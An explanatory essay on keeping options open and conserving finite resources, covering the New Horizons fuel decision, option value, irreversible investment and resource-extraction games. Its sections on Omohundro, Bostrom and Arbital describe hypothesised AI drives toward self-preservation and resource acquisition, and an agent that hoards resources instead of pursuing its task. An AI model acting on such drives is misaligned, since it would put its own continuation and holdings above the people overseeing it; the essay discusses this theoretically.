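# Keeping options open and conserving finite resources: a sign of intelligence or a means to other ends

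## The question and the concepts it needs

Some choices rule out later ones. An owner who fells an old forest cannot decide next year to keep it, and a country that burns all its oil in one decade has none to burn in the next. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers have long asked when a rational agent should hold back from such choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have since asked whether any capable goal-seeking system would tend to hold back, whatever its goals. An *option* is a course of action that an agent can still take later but need not take. An *irreversible choice* is one that nobody can undo, or that would take more money or effort to undo than the result would be worth. An *exhaustible resource* is a stock that shrinks with use and does not renew itself.

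The fuel on a space probe is such a stock. NASA's New Horizons flew past Pluto in July 2015 with some hydrazine left, and its team wanted to send it on to a second body in the Kuiper belt, the zone of icy objects beyond Neptune. According to Scientific American's *A New Billion-Mile Journey for New Horizons*, candidates it could reach on the remaining fuel were scarce until a search with the Hubble Space Telescope in 2014 found a handful. The team chose one called PT1, even though another, PT3, was brighter and probably bigger, because the probe was certain to reach PT1 on the fuel it had (Cosmic Log, 2015). PT1 also took less fuel to reach, which Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator, said in Astronomy's *New Horizons selects Kuiper Belt target* left "greater fuel reserves to protect against the unforeseen".

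"Save the fuel" is a poor summary of that decision, because the way to save fuel was to burn some promptly. The team had planned its steering burns for late October and early November 2015, and any delay would have required more. The team also gave up PT3, a known option, to protect others it could not name. It is hard to tell from outside whether the reserve has been worth keeping, but the probe still has fuel. Runyon (2026), in *SWAP, PEPSSI, and the secrets of the Solar System*, estimates that its power and fuel are enough to last until around 2050.

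### Four claims and a rival

An observer could draw four different lessons from the New Horizons decision, and they are easy to confuse. The *rationality claim* is that a rational agent should keep its options open. The *convergence claim* is that most of the things an agent could ultimately want would lead it to keep options open. The *sign claim* is that keeping options open is evidence that a system is intelligent. The *identity claim*, the strongest of the four, is that intelligence consists in keeping options open.

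One of these can be true without the others. The advice may be good for Stern's team and bad for a team whose only aim is a picture of the largest body within reach, which might do better to gamble on PT3. Even if most goals favour keeping options open, an observer would learn nothing about intelligence from seeing it done if mindless things did it just as often. And keeping options open could be a sign of intelligence without being what intelligence consists in, as smoke is a sign of fire.

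The identity claim has defenders. In *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay for the website Edge, the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that many intelligent-seeming behaviours may come from a single underlying drive to maximise future freedom of action. He infers that destructive acts would be highly unintelligent, since they tend to be hard to reverse. This is hard to accept, because a crew that demolishes a condemned tower does something destructive and irreversible, yet we don't think the crew unintelligent. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) makes a related proposal, drawn from biology, that motivation in living systems is fundamentally the maximisation of entropy (roughly, how widely a system's possible states spread out) under constraints, which have the role that reward has in other theories. Both are proposals about what intelligence or motivation *is*, so many examples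 of clever agents who happen to be careful would not establish either one.

Another possible explanation for any careful behaviour is that the agent simply likes having options. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. Suppose one woman renews her passport because she expects to travel. Another never goes anywhere but renews hers because she can't bear the thought of being unable to leave. Their behaviour differs only when renewal becomes expensive and neither expects to travel. The first woman then lets her passport lapse, while the second pays to renew hers.

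### Expected utility, discounting and the Markov decision process

The usual standard of rationality in this field is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. For each available act, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total.

Take a simpler probe than New Horizons, with invented numbers. It has fuel for one burn. A small body is in range now, and a visit would be worth 10. If the controllers wait a year, the small body will be out of range, but a survey has a 30% chance of finding a larger one worth 50. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 50 = 15, so they should wait. Cut the chance to 15% and waiting is worth 7.5, so they should burn. The tipping point is 20%. Nothing in this sum rewards caution as such, although waiting does let the controllers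 act on what the survey finds. (Economists call the gain from being able to act on later information, while the irreversible step is still untaken, *quasi-option value*.)

Discounting means giving less weight to results the later they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the 15 available in a year counts as 13.5 today, and the controllers still wait. With a factor of 0.6 it counts as 9, and they burn the fuel now. The goal and the odds are the same in both cases, and only the discount factor differs. Discounting does not always favor spending now, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent planning to gather more resources in the far future discounts the distant cost by the same factor as the distant gain, so the balance between them stays roughly the same. Discounting weakens the case for saving when the sacrifice comes now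 and the reward comes later, as it does for anyone deciding whether to save fuel.

Real agents choose again and again, and for that the standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (how much fuel, how far out), the actions available in each, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, a reward for what happens along the way, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on the history before them. The value of a state is the best an agent can expect from there if it goes on choosing well:

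V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best action is the one that maximizes the reward R for acting now plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the states s′ that may come next.

In the invented example, with γ at 0.9, holding fuel earns a reward of zero. The state "full tank" still has a value of 13.5, which comes entirely from the rewards the fuel may later make possible, so keeping fuel is an instrumental goal. If the designers add a reward of 2 for every year in which the tank is full, with no end date, keeping the fuel for ever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If the small body worth 10 is the only one the probe will ever find, the agent will then pass it by to keep the tank full. Keeping fuel has become a final goal, and the agent explores less well as a result.

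### Omohundro's argument from resources

In September 2007, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the convergence claim at a conference in San Francisco. His argument, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, starts from physics. Anything an agent does, including computing and building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do useful work). An agent can reuse space and matter, but not time or free energy. Having more of these four resources helps an agent achieve almost any goal.

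Omohundro then defines a *vulnerability* as something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own perspective. His standard example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so spends time and fuel driving in a circle. He also recalls a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month. He argues that evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals actually encounter, whereas a system able to redesign itself would have reason to look for all of them. He cites a theorem in the tradition of von Neumann and Savage, which says that a system with none of these vulnerabilities must act as an expected utility maximiser, which he describes as a device "for converting resources into expected utility".

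Four tendencies follow, which Omohundro calls drives. The efficiency drive is to do the same tasks with fewer resources, and the acquisition drive is to get more resources. The other two are self-preservation and creativity, which is the search for new subgoals that raise utility. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the talk, he allows that a system need not follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, though resisting it has an economic cost. A designer could, for instance, write a limit on resource use into the goal.

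How much of this supports conservation? Less than one might expect. The argument condemns waste, and spending a joule on something the agent wants is not waste. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, has rational systems trying to make every joule count, but also has them grabbing resources early so as to use them for longer. A device that converts resources into utility and never converts any has failed at its one job. The nearest thing to a rule of thrift is what he calls the resource balance principle. A body should divide its space between heart and lungs so that a little more of either would do equal good; if the heart would gain more, it should grow at the lungs' expense. Apply that across time instead of across organs and it becomes a rule about saving: keep a joule for tomorrow if it will do more good then than now, and otherwise spend it. (There is thrift of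 a more literal kind in his remarks on computing, where he notes that a reversible computation could in principle run without increasing entropy.)

An agent's vulnerability to exploitation also may not lead it to become rational. Bostrom observes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses money only if a clever bookie exploits them. An agent that expects no bookies, or never bets, may reasonably decide that fixing the incoherence isn't worth the effort. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and they and others have since tried to replace these arguments with theorems.

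### What makes an instrumental goal convergent

Bostrom gave the usual definition of a convergent instrumental goal, which is one that would make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he holds that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent goal among modern humans, but they don't feel driven to do it.

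Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He doesn't list keeping options open or thrift. Both are closely related to resource acquisition, but each needs its own argument. A good reason for care is Bostrom's own example of the sea squirt, whose way of life involves giving up nearly every option. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

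Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference entry on AI alignment that sets out the ideas of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a stricter test. To call a strategy convergent, one has to believe that for most goals no policy outside it does better. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco gets a traveller there, which beats doing nothing, but it isn't a convergent strategy if someone else sells a ticket for $400. Similarly, the usefulness of options isn't enough to show that keeping them open is convergent. Early commitment must also be the worse policy for most goals, and the sea squirt shows that this condition can fail.

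The Arbital entry also bears on the rival explanation, because it argues that an agent can follow a convergent strategy without valuing that strategy for its own sake. People on aeroplanes bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. Likewise, a machine built to make paperclips would gather metal without valuing metal. If its designers did make it value metal, it might hoard metal instead of making paperclips, like the probe that coasts on with a full tank. Evolved creatures are a less clear case. Natural selection has given humans a curiosity that doesn't depend on calculating what information is worth, and it could have given them a desire for open options in the same way.

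### What would make conservation a sign

The same entry opens with travellers who land on a distant planet and find a structure of giant metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. They do not know what it is for, but they conclude that some intelligence built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently would serve a vast range of purposes a builder might have.

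An observation is a sign of intelligence when it is more probable in an intelligent system than in an unintelligent one, and the strength of the sign depends on the ratio between those two probabilities. The inference about the cables therefore depends on both the convergence of goals and the fact that geology does not make superconducting power lines, which the story can leave unstated because it is so obvious. Applying the same argument to a system that saves its fuel would also require showing that unintelligent systems are less likely to do so.

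Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that 60% of goal-directed systems conserve a scarce resource, in line with the convergence claim that most do, and that 50% of other systems do too. An observer who gives a system a 50% chance of having a goal, and then sees it conserve, should move only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. If 80% of the other systems conserved, seeing conservation would count *against* a goal, and the observer should drop to about 43%. Now suppose that only 1% of alien builders would use superconducting cables, but that natural processes produce them once in a million cases. Seeing the cables should move the same observer from 50% to 99.99%, almost entirely because natural processes so rarely produce them.

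Nobody has measured these rates over all systems, but it is easy to think of mindless systems that conserve resources. An undrilled oil field, for example, keeps all its oil. Omohundro extends the drives to insect hives and bacteria, which supports the convergence claim but weakens the sign claim, at least for anyone who wouldn't call a bacterium intelligent. Whether a bacterium counts as intelligent depends on the definition. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and a bacterium might qualify. It probably would not qualify under Bostrom's definition, which requires prediction and planning.

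A better sign of intelligence would be conserving a resource but spending it when that serves the goal better. The Arbital entry gives the example of chess programs, which protect their pawns in most positions but sacrifice one immediately when that gives the best chance of checkmate. The controllers of the invented probe wait when the odds of a better target are 30% and burn fuel when they are 15%. An oil field doesn't switch between conserving and spending in this way. If 40% of goal-directed systems did so and only 2% of others did (these figures are also invented), a single clear case would raise the undecided observer's probability that the system is goal-directed to about 95%.

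## Proofs about choices that cannot be undone

In the invented probe example, the controllers gain by waiting because the survey results will arrive before they have to spend their fuel. Two papers published in 1974 proved that such gains are general. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land, and the economist Claude Henry considered irreversible investment. Cost-benefit analysts at the time commonly replaced each uncertain payoff with its average and compared the totals. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits he did this himself. The two 1974 papers showed that if information will arrive before the next decision, this shortcut biases the analyst towards irreversible acts.

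### The forest example

Suppose an owner can either preserve a forest or develop it by clearing it for farmland. Developing pays 60 in each of two periods. Preserving pays 50 in the first period and either 0 or 100 in the second, with equal chance, depending on whether botanists find a useful drug in one of the plants. An owner who preserves the forest now can still develop it at the start of the second period, but an owner who develops it now has no choice left. These figures are invented and, for now, not discounted.

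Developing now gives 60 + 60 = 120. An owner who works with averages values the preserved forest at 50 in the second period. That is less than 60, so she would plan to develop it then, and waiting would give her 50 + 60 = 110. She develops at once. But suppose the botanists will report before the second period. She will then keep the forest if it is worth 100 and develop it for 60 if it is worth nothing. Her second-period payoff averages 80, so waiting gives 50 + 80 = 130, and she should wait.

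The odds and the payoffs are the same in both calculations. The difference is that the first owner averages and then picks the better act, while the second picks the better act in each case and then averages. Write B(0, θ) for the second-period payoff of preserving when the facts turn out to be θ, B(1, θ) for that of developing, and E for the average over θ. The proof rests on one inequality:

E[ max{ B(0, θ), B(1, θ) } ] ≥ max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }

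In the forest example the left side is 80 and the right side is 60. The inequality always holds, because someone who learns θ can ignore it and do whatever looked best on average. She can't do worse than someone who never learns it, and she does better if some possible news would change her choice. Someone who has already developed the forest gains nothing from the news, so learning can raise the value of waiting but not of developing now.

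Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, conclude that when the choice is between full development and none, the prospect of learning never turns a decision to preserve into a decision to develop. This holds even for an owner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about her average payoff in dollars.

Fisher and Hanemann also calculate the quasi-option value in a partly hypothetical case, in which a planner decides whether to preserve or develop the habitat of a plant nobody has found yet. The plant is real. It is a wild perennial relative of maize that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and plant breeders hoped to use it to produce a perennial crop. Fisher and Hanemann assume a one in four chance that preserving the land brings any future benefit. The average future benefit is $0.76 billion for preserving and $3.11 billion for developing. Even so, the quasi-option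 value is $0.33 billion. The planner should develop only if developing beats preserving by more than $0.33 billion in the first period, whereas a planner working with averages would develop for any first-period advantage.

The same inequality is central to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good considered someone who maximises expected utility, revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and can look at some free evidence before choosing among a fixed set of acts. He proved that looking first never lowers her expected utility, and raises it if there is some chance the evidence will change which act is best. The theorem requires the information to be free, but the forest owner gives up 10 in the first period to get hers, because the preserved forest pays 50 and farmland would have paid 60. Good's theorem guarantees that, once she has waited, looking at the botanists'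 report won't lower her expected utility, but not that the report is worth waiting for.

### Two measures of what waiting is worth

Economists have valued the option to develop later in this example at 20 and at 10, and each figure is the correct answer to a different question.

The quasi-option value is 20, which is the value of waiting with learning (130) minus the value of waiting without it (110). In *Information and the concept of option value*, Michael Hanemann (1989) related this number to the value of information, which is what a decision-maker would pay to learn something before choosing. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, the amount the report is worth to an owner who will preserve the forest for now in any case. An owner who has not decided would compare the value of her best plan with the report (130) and without it (120), and would pay only 10 for the report.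 Fisher and Hanemann show that the conditional value is always at least as large as the unconditional one.

The net gain from waiting is 10, the value of waiting with learning (130) minus the value of developing now (120). Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, identifies this as the option value used by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applied the theory of financial options to business investment. Strictly, their measure is the value of the best plan when the owner can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when she must develop now or never. Preserving for ever is worth 100 on average, so the best now-or-never plan is to develop, which is worth 120, and the difference is again 10.

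Now raise the first-period payoff of developing from 60 to 85, and leave everything else alone.

| | Developing pays 60 at first | Developing pays 85 at first |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 120 | 145 |
| Wait, learn nothing | 110 | 110 |
| Wait and learn | 130 | 130 |
| Quasi-option value | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting with learning, less developing now | 10 | −15 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 10 | 0 |

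The owner should now develop at once, but the quasi-option value is still 20 because it is calculated on the assumption that she waits. The Dixit-Pindyck value falls to zero, and it can't be negative because nobody has to use an option. Knowing only that "the option value is 20" is therefore not enough to decide whether to develop.

Under Traeger's rule, which uses the quasi-option value correctly, the owner should develop now only if the net present value of developing is greater than the sum of the quasi-option value and what Traeger calls the simple option value. The net present value is the total from developing less the total from never developing, which is 120 − 100 = 20 in the original case. The simple option value is the value of being able to develop later, without any news, which is 110 − 100 = 10. The two option values add up to 30, which is more than 20, so she waits. With the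 higher payoff, the net present value is 45 and she develops.

Economists have made opposite mistakes by confusing the two measures. A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that he had calculated the net benefit of preserving, which can be negative. In a 1997 paper, Fisher claimed that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are the same. Traeger, extending a correction by Mensink and Requate, shows that they are equal only in special cases.

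The 1985 paper also offers the most practical reading of the number, as a tax on developing now. An analyst who insists on using averages will decide correctly if she has to pay 20 to develop now. In the original case, developing is then worth 100 after the tax, less than the 110 she expects from waiting, so she waits. With the higher payoff, it is worth 125 after the tax, and she develops. Arrow and Fisher had meant only that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, and that the decision-maker then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

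These results give the convergence claim some support but don't establish it. Quasi-option value is never negative, whatever the agent wants, so the prospect of useful news gives agents with very different goals a reason to wait. But their goals also affect how much they lose by waiting. An owner who needs money this year may have the payoffs in the right-hand column, and the convergence claim holds only if such owners are in the minority.

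"Option value" is also the name of an older idea. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that people may be willing to pay to keep a park open even if they never visit it. Later economists defined his option value as the most a person would pay for guaranteed access, minus the average benefit she expects from using the park. Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit, and a visit would be worth $40 to her. Her average benefit is $20. If she would pay at most $23 now for guaranteed access, her option value is $3. A man with the same average benefit who expects to be short of money only in the years when he stays at home might pay just $18, so his option value would be −$2. Fisher notes that this value depends on attitudes to risk and can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher gave their own concept a different name because it involves learning something before making a further choice,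 which nobody in this example does.

### The Dixit-Pindyck threshold

These results are relevant to most business investment because, as Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the firm can't get its money back and can usually delay spending it until it knows more about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck's book begins with a factory that costs $1,600 and will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chance. At 10% interest, building now earns an average profit of $600. Waiting a year, and building only if the price has gone up, earns an average of $773 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $173. The firm loses a year's sales but avoids the risk of spending $1,600 on a factory worth only $1,100.

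In the book's main model the news never stops coming. The value V of the finished project moves up and down at random, and the volatility σ measures how much it typically moves in a year. The firm can invest at any time, at a cost I. The payout rate δ is the income, as a share of V, that the firm misses each year by not yet owning the project, and r is the interest rate. The firm should invest when V reaches a threshold V*:

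V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

If r and δ are both 4% and volatility is 20%, then σ² is 0.04, the term (r − δ)/σ² is zero, the square root is √2.25 = 1.5, and β is 2. The threshold is therefore 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A firm that followed the usual rule of investing whenever a project is worth more than it costs would invest far too early.

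A firm that invests gives up the right to choose when to invest. If the project costs 100 and β is 2, that right is worth V²/400. The formula follows from two conditions. At the threshold, the right must be worth exactly the profit from investing, and both must rise at the same rate as V increases, since otherwise the firm could do better by moving the threshold. When the project is worth 150, investing brings a profit of 50 but ends a right worth 56.25. At 200, the profit and the right are both worth 100, so the firm loses nothing by investing.

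The factor of two depends on volatility and the payout rate. With 10% volatility the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost, and with 40% it rises to about 3.7. If volatility stays at 20% but the payout rate rises to 8%, each year of delay costs twice as much and the threshold is again about 1.4. Firms' own records would show whether managers wait this long.

### When waiting doesn't pay

If the botanists are never going to report, waiting is worth 110 and the forest owner should develop. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility don't justify changing the decision rule unless there is also an opportunity to learn. What the owner learns must also be able to change the decision. If the preserved forest were going to pay either 0 or 55, the owner would develop it in the second period whatever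 the botanists found, so the quasi-option value would be zero. When no report is due, an owner who wants options only as a means would develop the forest, while one who wants them for their own sake might go on paying to keep it, like the woman who renews a passport she will never use.

Impatience can also make waiting a mistake. With a discount factor of γ per period, waiting with learning is worth 50 + 80γ and developing now is worth 60 + 60γ, so the owner should wait only if γ is above 0.5.

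Sometimes the best plan begins with a small irreversible step, because acting is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper gives the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out what is there. Suppose developing a field costs 100 and the oil is worth 220 or nothing, with equal chance. Developing the whole field at once gains 10 on average, and the company learns nothing by waiting. But if a test well costs 5 and shows whether there is oil, drilling it first and developing the field only if it finds oil gains ½ × 120 − 5 = 55 on average.

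Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, had used cases like this against Arrow and Fisher. Fisher and Hanemann accept the logic but doubt that it applies to most disputes about wild land, where people are usually unsure what the land is worth if left alone. Learning that may not require development. Botanists, for example, can study a plant without clearing the forest. The argument also supports only as much development as a company needs in order to learn, so if one well is enough, it supports drilling only one.

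Rivals are another reason not to wait. Waiting is worth $773 to the widget firm only if the opportunity will still be there next year. If a competitor may build first and leave the firm with nothing, and building now would prevent this, waiting is worth $773 multiplied by the chance that the competitor stays away. Once the chance of losing the market is above about 22%, the firm should build now and take the $600. An irreversible step can even help because it is irreversible. Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and conflict, gave the example of soldiers who burn a bridge behind them. Their enemy now knows that they can't retreat, and may decide not to attack. Good's theorem doesn't cover such cases because it leaves out other people who react to what an agent knows or can still do.

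So far, only clearing the forest has been irreversible. Suppose that preserving it through the first period also requires spending 15 on fire protection. If the owner buys fire engines that she can resell at full price if she later clears the land, she loses the 15 only when she keeps the forest, which is half the time. Waiting is then worth 130 − 7.5 = 122.5, more than the 120 from developing now, so she should still wait. If she has to spend the 15 on a watchtower that nobody would buy, that spending is irreversible too. Waiting is then worth only 115, and she should develop now.

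Climate policy can be irreversible in two ways. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, but a country that builds expensive equipment to cut its emissions can't recover the money if it later learns that the damage is slight. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, credit the second point to the economist Charles Kolstad. In his 1996 model, countries can't scale back their pollution controls from one period to the next, and strong early cuts are no longer the best policy. Advice to keep options open doesn't help a government choose here, because cutting emissions now preserves the option of a cooler planet, while waiting preserves the option of spending the money on something else. The government has to compare the size of each possible loss and the chance of regretting it.

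### Choices that are a matter of degree

Most people who use up something irreplaceable decide how much of it to use, not just whether to use it all. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the owner can develop any fraction of the land. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general condition for determining whether the prospect of better information will raise or lower the amount people choose to use.

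In his model an agent chooses an amount x, then sees a signal, revises her probabilities for the possible states of the world to p, and chooses again. J(x, p) is the highest expected payoff she can still reach, given x and p. The condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, meaning how much a little more x would add to that payoff. If the slope is a convex function of p (one that bends upwards, like a bowl), the prospect of better information leads her to choose an x at least as large as before. If it is concave, she chooses an x no larger than before. If it is neither, some improvements in information will raise x and others will lower it.

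Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. Someone who learns nothing more about it by tomorrow will still put the chance at 50%, while someone who learns everything will put it at 0% or 100%. Better information therefore spreads out the beliefs an agent may come to hold. If a function curves upwards, its average over two spread-out points is higher than its value halfway between them. When the slope of J has this shape, the prospect of better information raises the expected value of extra x today.

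Some of Epstein's cases give the answer Arrow and Fisher would have expected. A planner who can pave more farmland later but can't turn a road back into a field should pave less now if better information is coming. A manufacturer who can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one should likewise order fewer of them early.

For saving, however, Epstein proves that the prospect of better information can lead a rational person to consume more now, even though consumption is irreversible. The effect depends on her relative risk aversion, R, which measures how quickly extra money loses value to her as she gets richer. If she consumes 1% more, an extra dollar is worth about R% less to her. In Epstein's model, the prospect of information increases present saving if R is below 1, reduces it if R is above 1, and has no effect if R is exactly 1.

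Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three years and doesn't discount the future. What she saves in the first year keeps its value, but what she invests in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. If R is ½, she consumes 28.1 in the first year when she won't know the return before investing, and 26.2 when she will. If R is 2, she consumes 28.9 without the information and 29.7 with it.

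Money carried into the second year is more useful to someone who will know how to invest it, which gives her a reason to save. But she also expects to live better in later years, so she has less need to go without now. When R is high, extra money in good years is worth little to her, and the second effect outweighs the first. The net effect is small with these figures, but it is the opposite of the forest owner's.

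Gollier and colleagues found a similar tipping point when they looked for an economic basis for the precautionary principle. The version in the Rio Declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible environmental damage. In their model, people consume something that may prove toxic. The damage depends on how much has built up, and scientists will report on its severity before the second period. Should people consume less now because a report is coming? For small risks, or when the damage can take only two values, the answer is yes only if

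−v‴/v″ ≥ 2 × (−v″/v′)

where v is the utility of second-period consumption and the primes mark its first, second and third derivatives. On the right is twice a standard measure of risk aversion. The left side is a measure of *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. If relative risk aversion is a constant R and consumption is c, prudence is (R + 1)/c and risk aversion is R/c. The condition then reduces to R ≤ 1, the same dividing line as in the savings example. For people above it, the expected report is a reason to consume more of the suspect substance now.

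These calculations put no limit on how fast people can remove the accumulated substance. Gollier and colleagues then assume that people can't remove it faster than it decays naturally. This limit strengthens the case for consuming less in the first period when the condition on prudence is met. In a numerical example with R at ½, better information lowers first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit, and from 10 to below 2 with it. When R is 2, the two effects oppose each other, and a little more information can raise or lower consumption.

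Economists disagree about how much damage such cases do to the original result. Gollier and Treich write that the argument from uncertainty to flexibility has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh it. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue against both Epstein and Gollier and colleagues that the effect holds widely and that the exceptions are rather special. They consider the condition on prudence sufficient but not necessary, so a decision-maker who does not meet it may still have reason to hold back. The dispute is partly about how general the result should be. Gollier and colleagues wanted one that holds for every improvement in information, and a condition can be necessary for that without being necessary in a particular case.

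Even so, the exceptions don't require unusual preferences. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, which also defends the effect, finds that it fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are reluctant to let their consumption vary from year to year. In the savings example, that elasticity is 1/R, so the person with an R of 2 has an elasticity of one half. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of R from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to show whether most people are on the same side of the threshold as she is.

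## Proofs about using up a finite stock

The saver in Epstein's model spent faster or slower depending on what she expected to learn. An agent that expects to learn nothing and knows exactly how much it has must still decide how fast to use it. Suppose the staff of a weather station on a remote island have 100 tonnes of diesel and will never get more. How much should they burn in the first year?

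### A stock of known size

The staff should plan so that no tonne would do more good in a different year. If u(c) is the utility of burning c tonnes in a year, its slope u′(c) is the good that a little more diesel would do. With a discount factor of γ a year, the best plan satisfies

γᵗ × u′(cₜ) = the same number in every year t

If the left side were higher in year 5 than in year 2, the staff could do better by saving some of year 2's diesel for year 5, and they should keep shifting diesel until the two years' values were equal.

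Now let utility be the logarithm of c, so that doubling the year's diesel always adds the same amount of utility. (Relative risk aversion, the R of the savings example, is then exactly 1.) The slope of utility is 1/c, so with γ at 0.9 the rule makes each year's use 90% of the previous year's. The series 10, 9, 8.1 and so on adds up to 100, so the staff should burn 10 tonnes in the first year and 10% of whatever remains in each later year. After ten years they have about 35 tonnes left. In general, they should burn a share 1 − γ of the remaining stock each year. Equally rational staff with a discount factor of 0.5 should therefore burn half the tank in the first year.

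The shape of the utility function also affects the pace. With γ still at 0.9, if R is 2, the staff dislike lean years more and burn only 5% of the tank each year. If R is ½, they burn 19%.

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling derived the same rule for a mine owner who wants only money. She will spread her sales over time only if the profit on a tonne (its price minus the cost of digging it up) rises at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, she would earn more by selling everything now and banking the money, and if it rose faster, she would leave everything in the ground. At 5% interest, a tonne that earns $50 today must earn $52.50 next year and about $81 in ten years. Hotelling assumed a single deposit and complete certainty. Herfindahl showed in 1967 that an owner with several deposits should empty the cheapest to mine first, as Kemp and Long (2007) recount in *Extracting Several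 Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*. Her profit per tonne then drops each time she moves to a costlier deposit.

### Danger and rivals

Suppose there is also a 20% chance each year that fire destroys the tank. The staff would then have to leave the island, and the fuel they had saved would do them no good. A tonne they keep has only an 80% chance of being there next year, so the discount factor effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They should burn 28% of the tank a year.

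They should burn the diesel faster only because the fire would destroy all of it. If it destroyed half, or even 99%, they should go back to burning 10%. A fire would then destroy part of each tonne they saved, but the rest would be worth more to them because they would have less diesel. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel out.

Rivals also give an agent a reason to hurry. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) studied two parties who fish the same waters, each of whom takes account of what the other will do. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, give the solution for logarithmic utility, and it also covers a stock that doesn't regrow. Suppose two stations share the tank, and each decides every year how much to burn after looking at the gauge. Each takes a share of

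(1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

which is 9.1% when γ is 0.9. Together they burn about 18%. A tonne that one station leaves in the tank is no longer all its own, because the other will take 9.1% of it next year. The effective discount factor is therefore 0.9 × 0.909, or 0.818, as if there were a small yearly risk of fire. With ten stations the same reasoning gives 53% a year.

| | Share burned each year | Tonnes left after ten years |
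|---|---|---|
| One station | 10% | 35 |
| One station, 20% yearly risk of losing everything | 28% | 4, if there is no fire |
| Two rival stations | 18% | 13 |
| Two stations bound by fixed plans | 10% | 35 |

Both rivals lose by burning the diesel so quickly. If each burned 5% a year instead, it would use less diesel for the first seven years and more in every later year. The change would benefit each as much as having 30% more diesel every year.

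The last row of the table is Amir and Nannerup's own result. They suppose that each party commits at the start to a fixed list of amounts for all future years. Whatever one station leaves in the tank will then still be there for it later, because the other can't respond by taking more. Each plans to burn 5, 4.5, 4.05 tonnes and so on, and neither can gain by changing its plan alone. So two stations that cannot react to the gauge do better than two that can. Good's theorem doesn't cover rivals. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could make fishing fleets submit long-term catch plans and stick to them. This would work only if chance had little effect on the stock and one fleet's catch did not lower the price for another.

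Memory can have some of the same effect. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) lets each party's behaviour depend on what the other did before. Each station might burn 5% as long as the other does, and switch to 9.1% for good if the other ever burns more. In the diesel example, this threat is enough to keep both at 5%, because a station that cheats gains in one year but loses more later.

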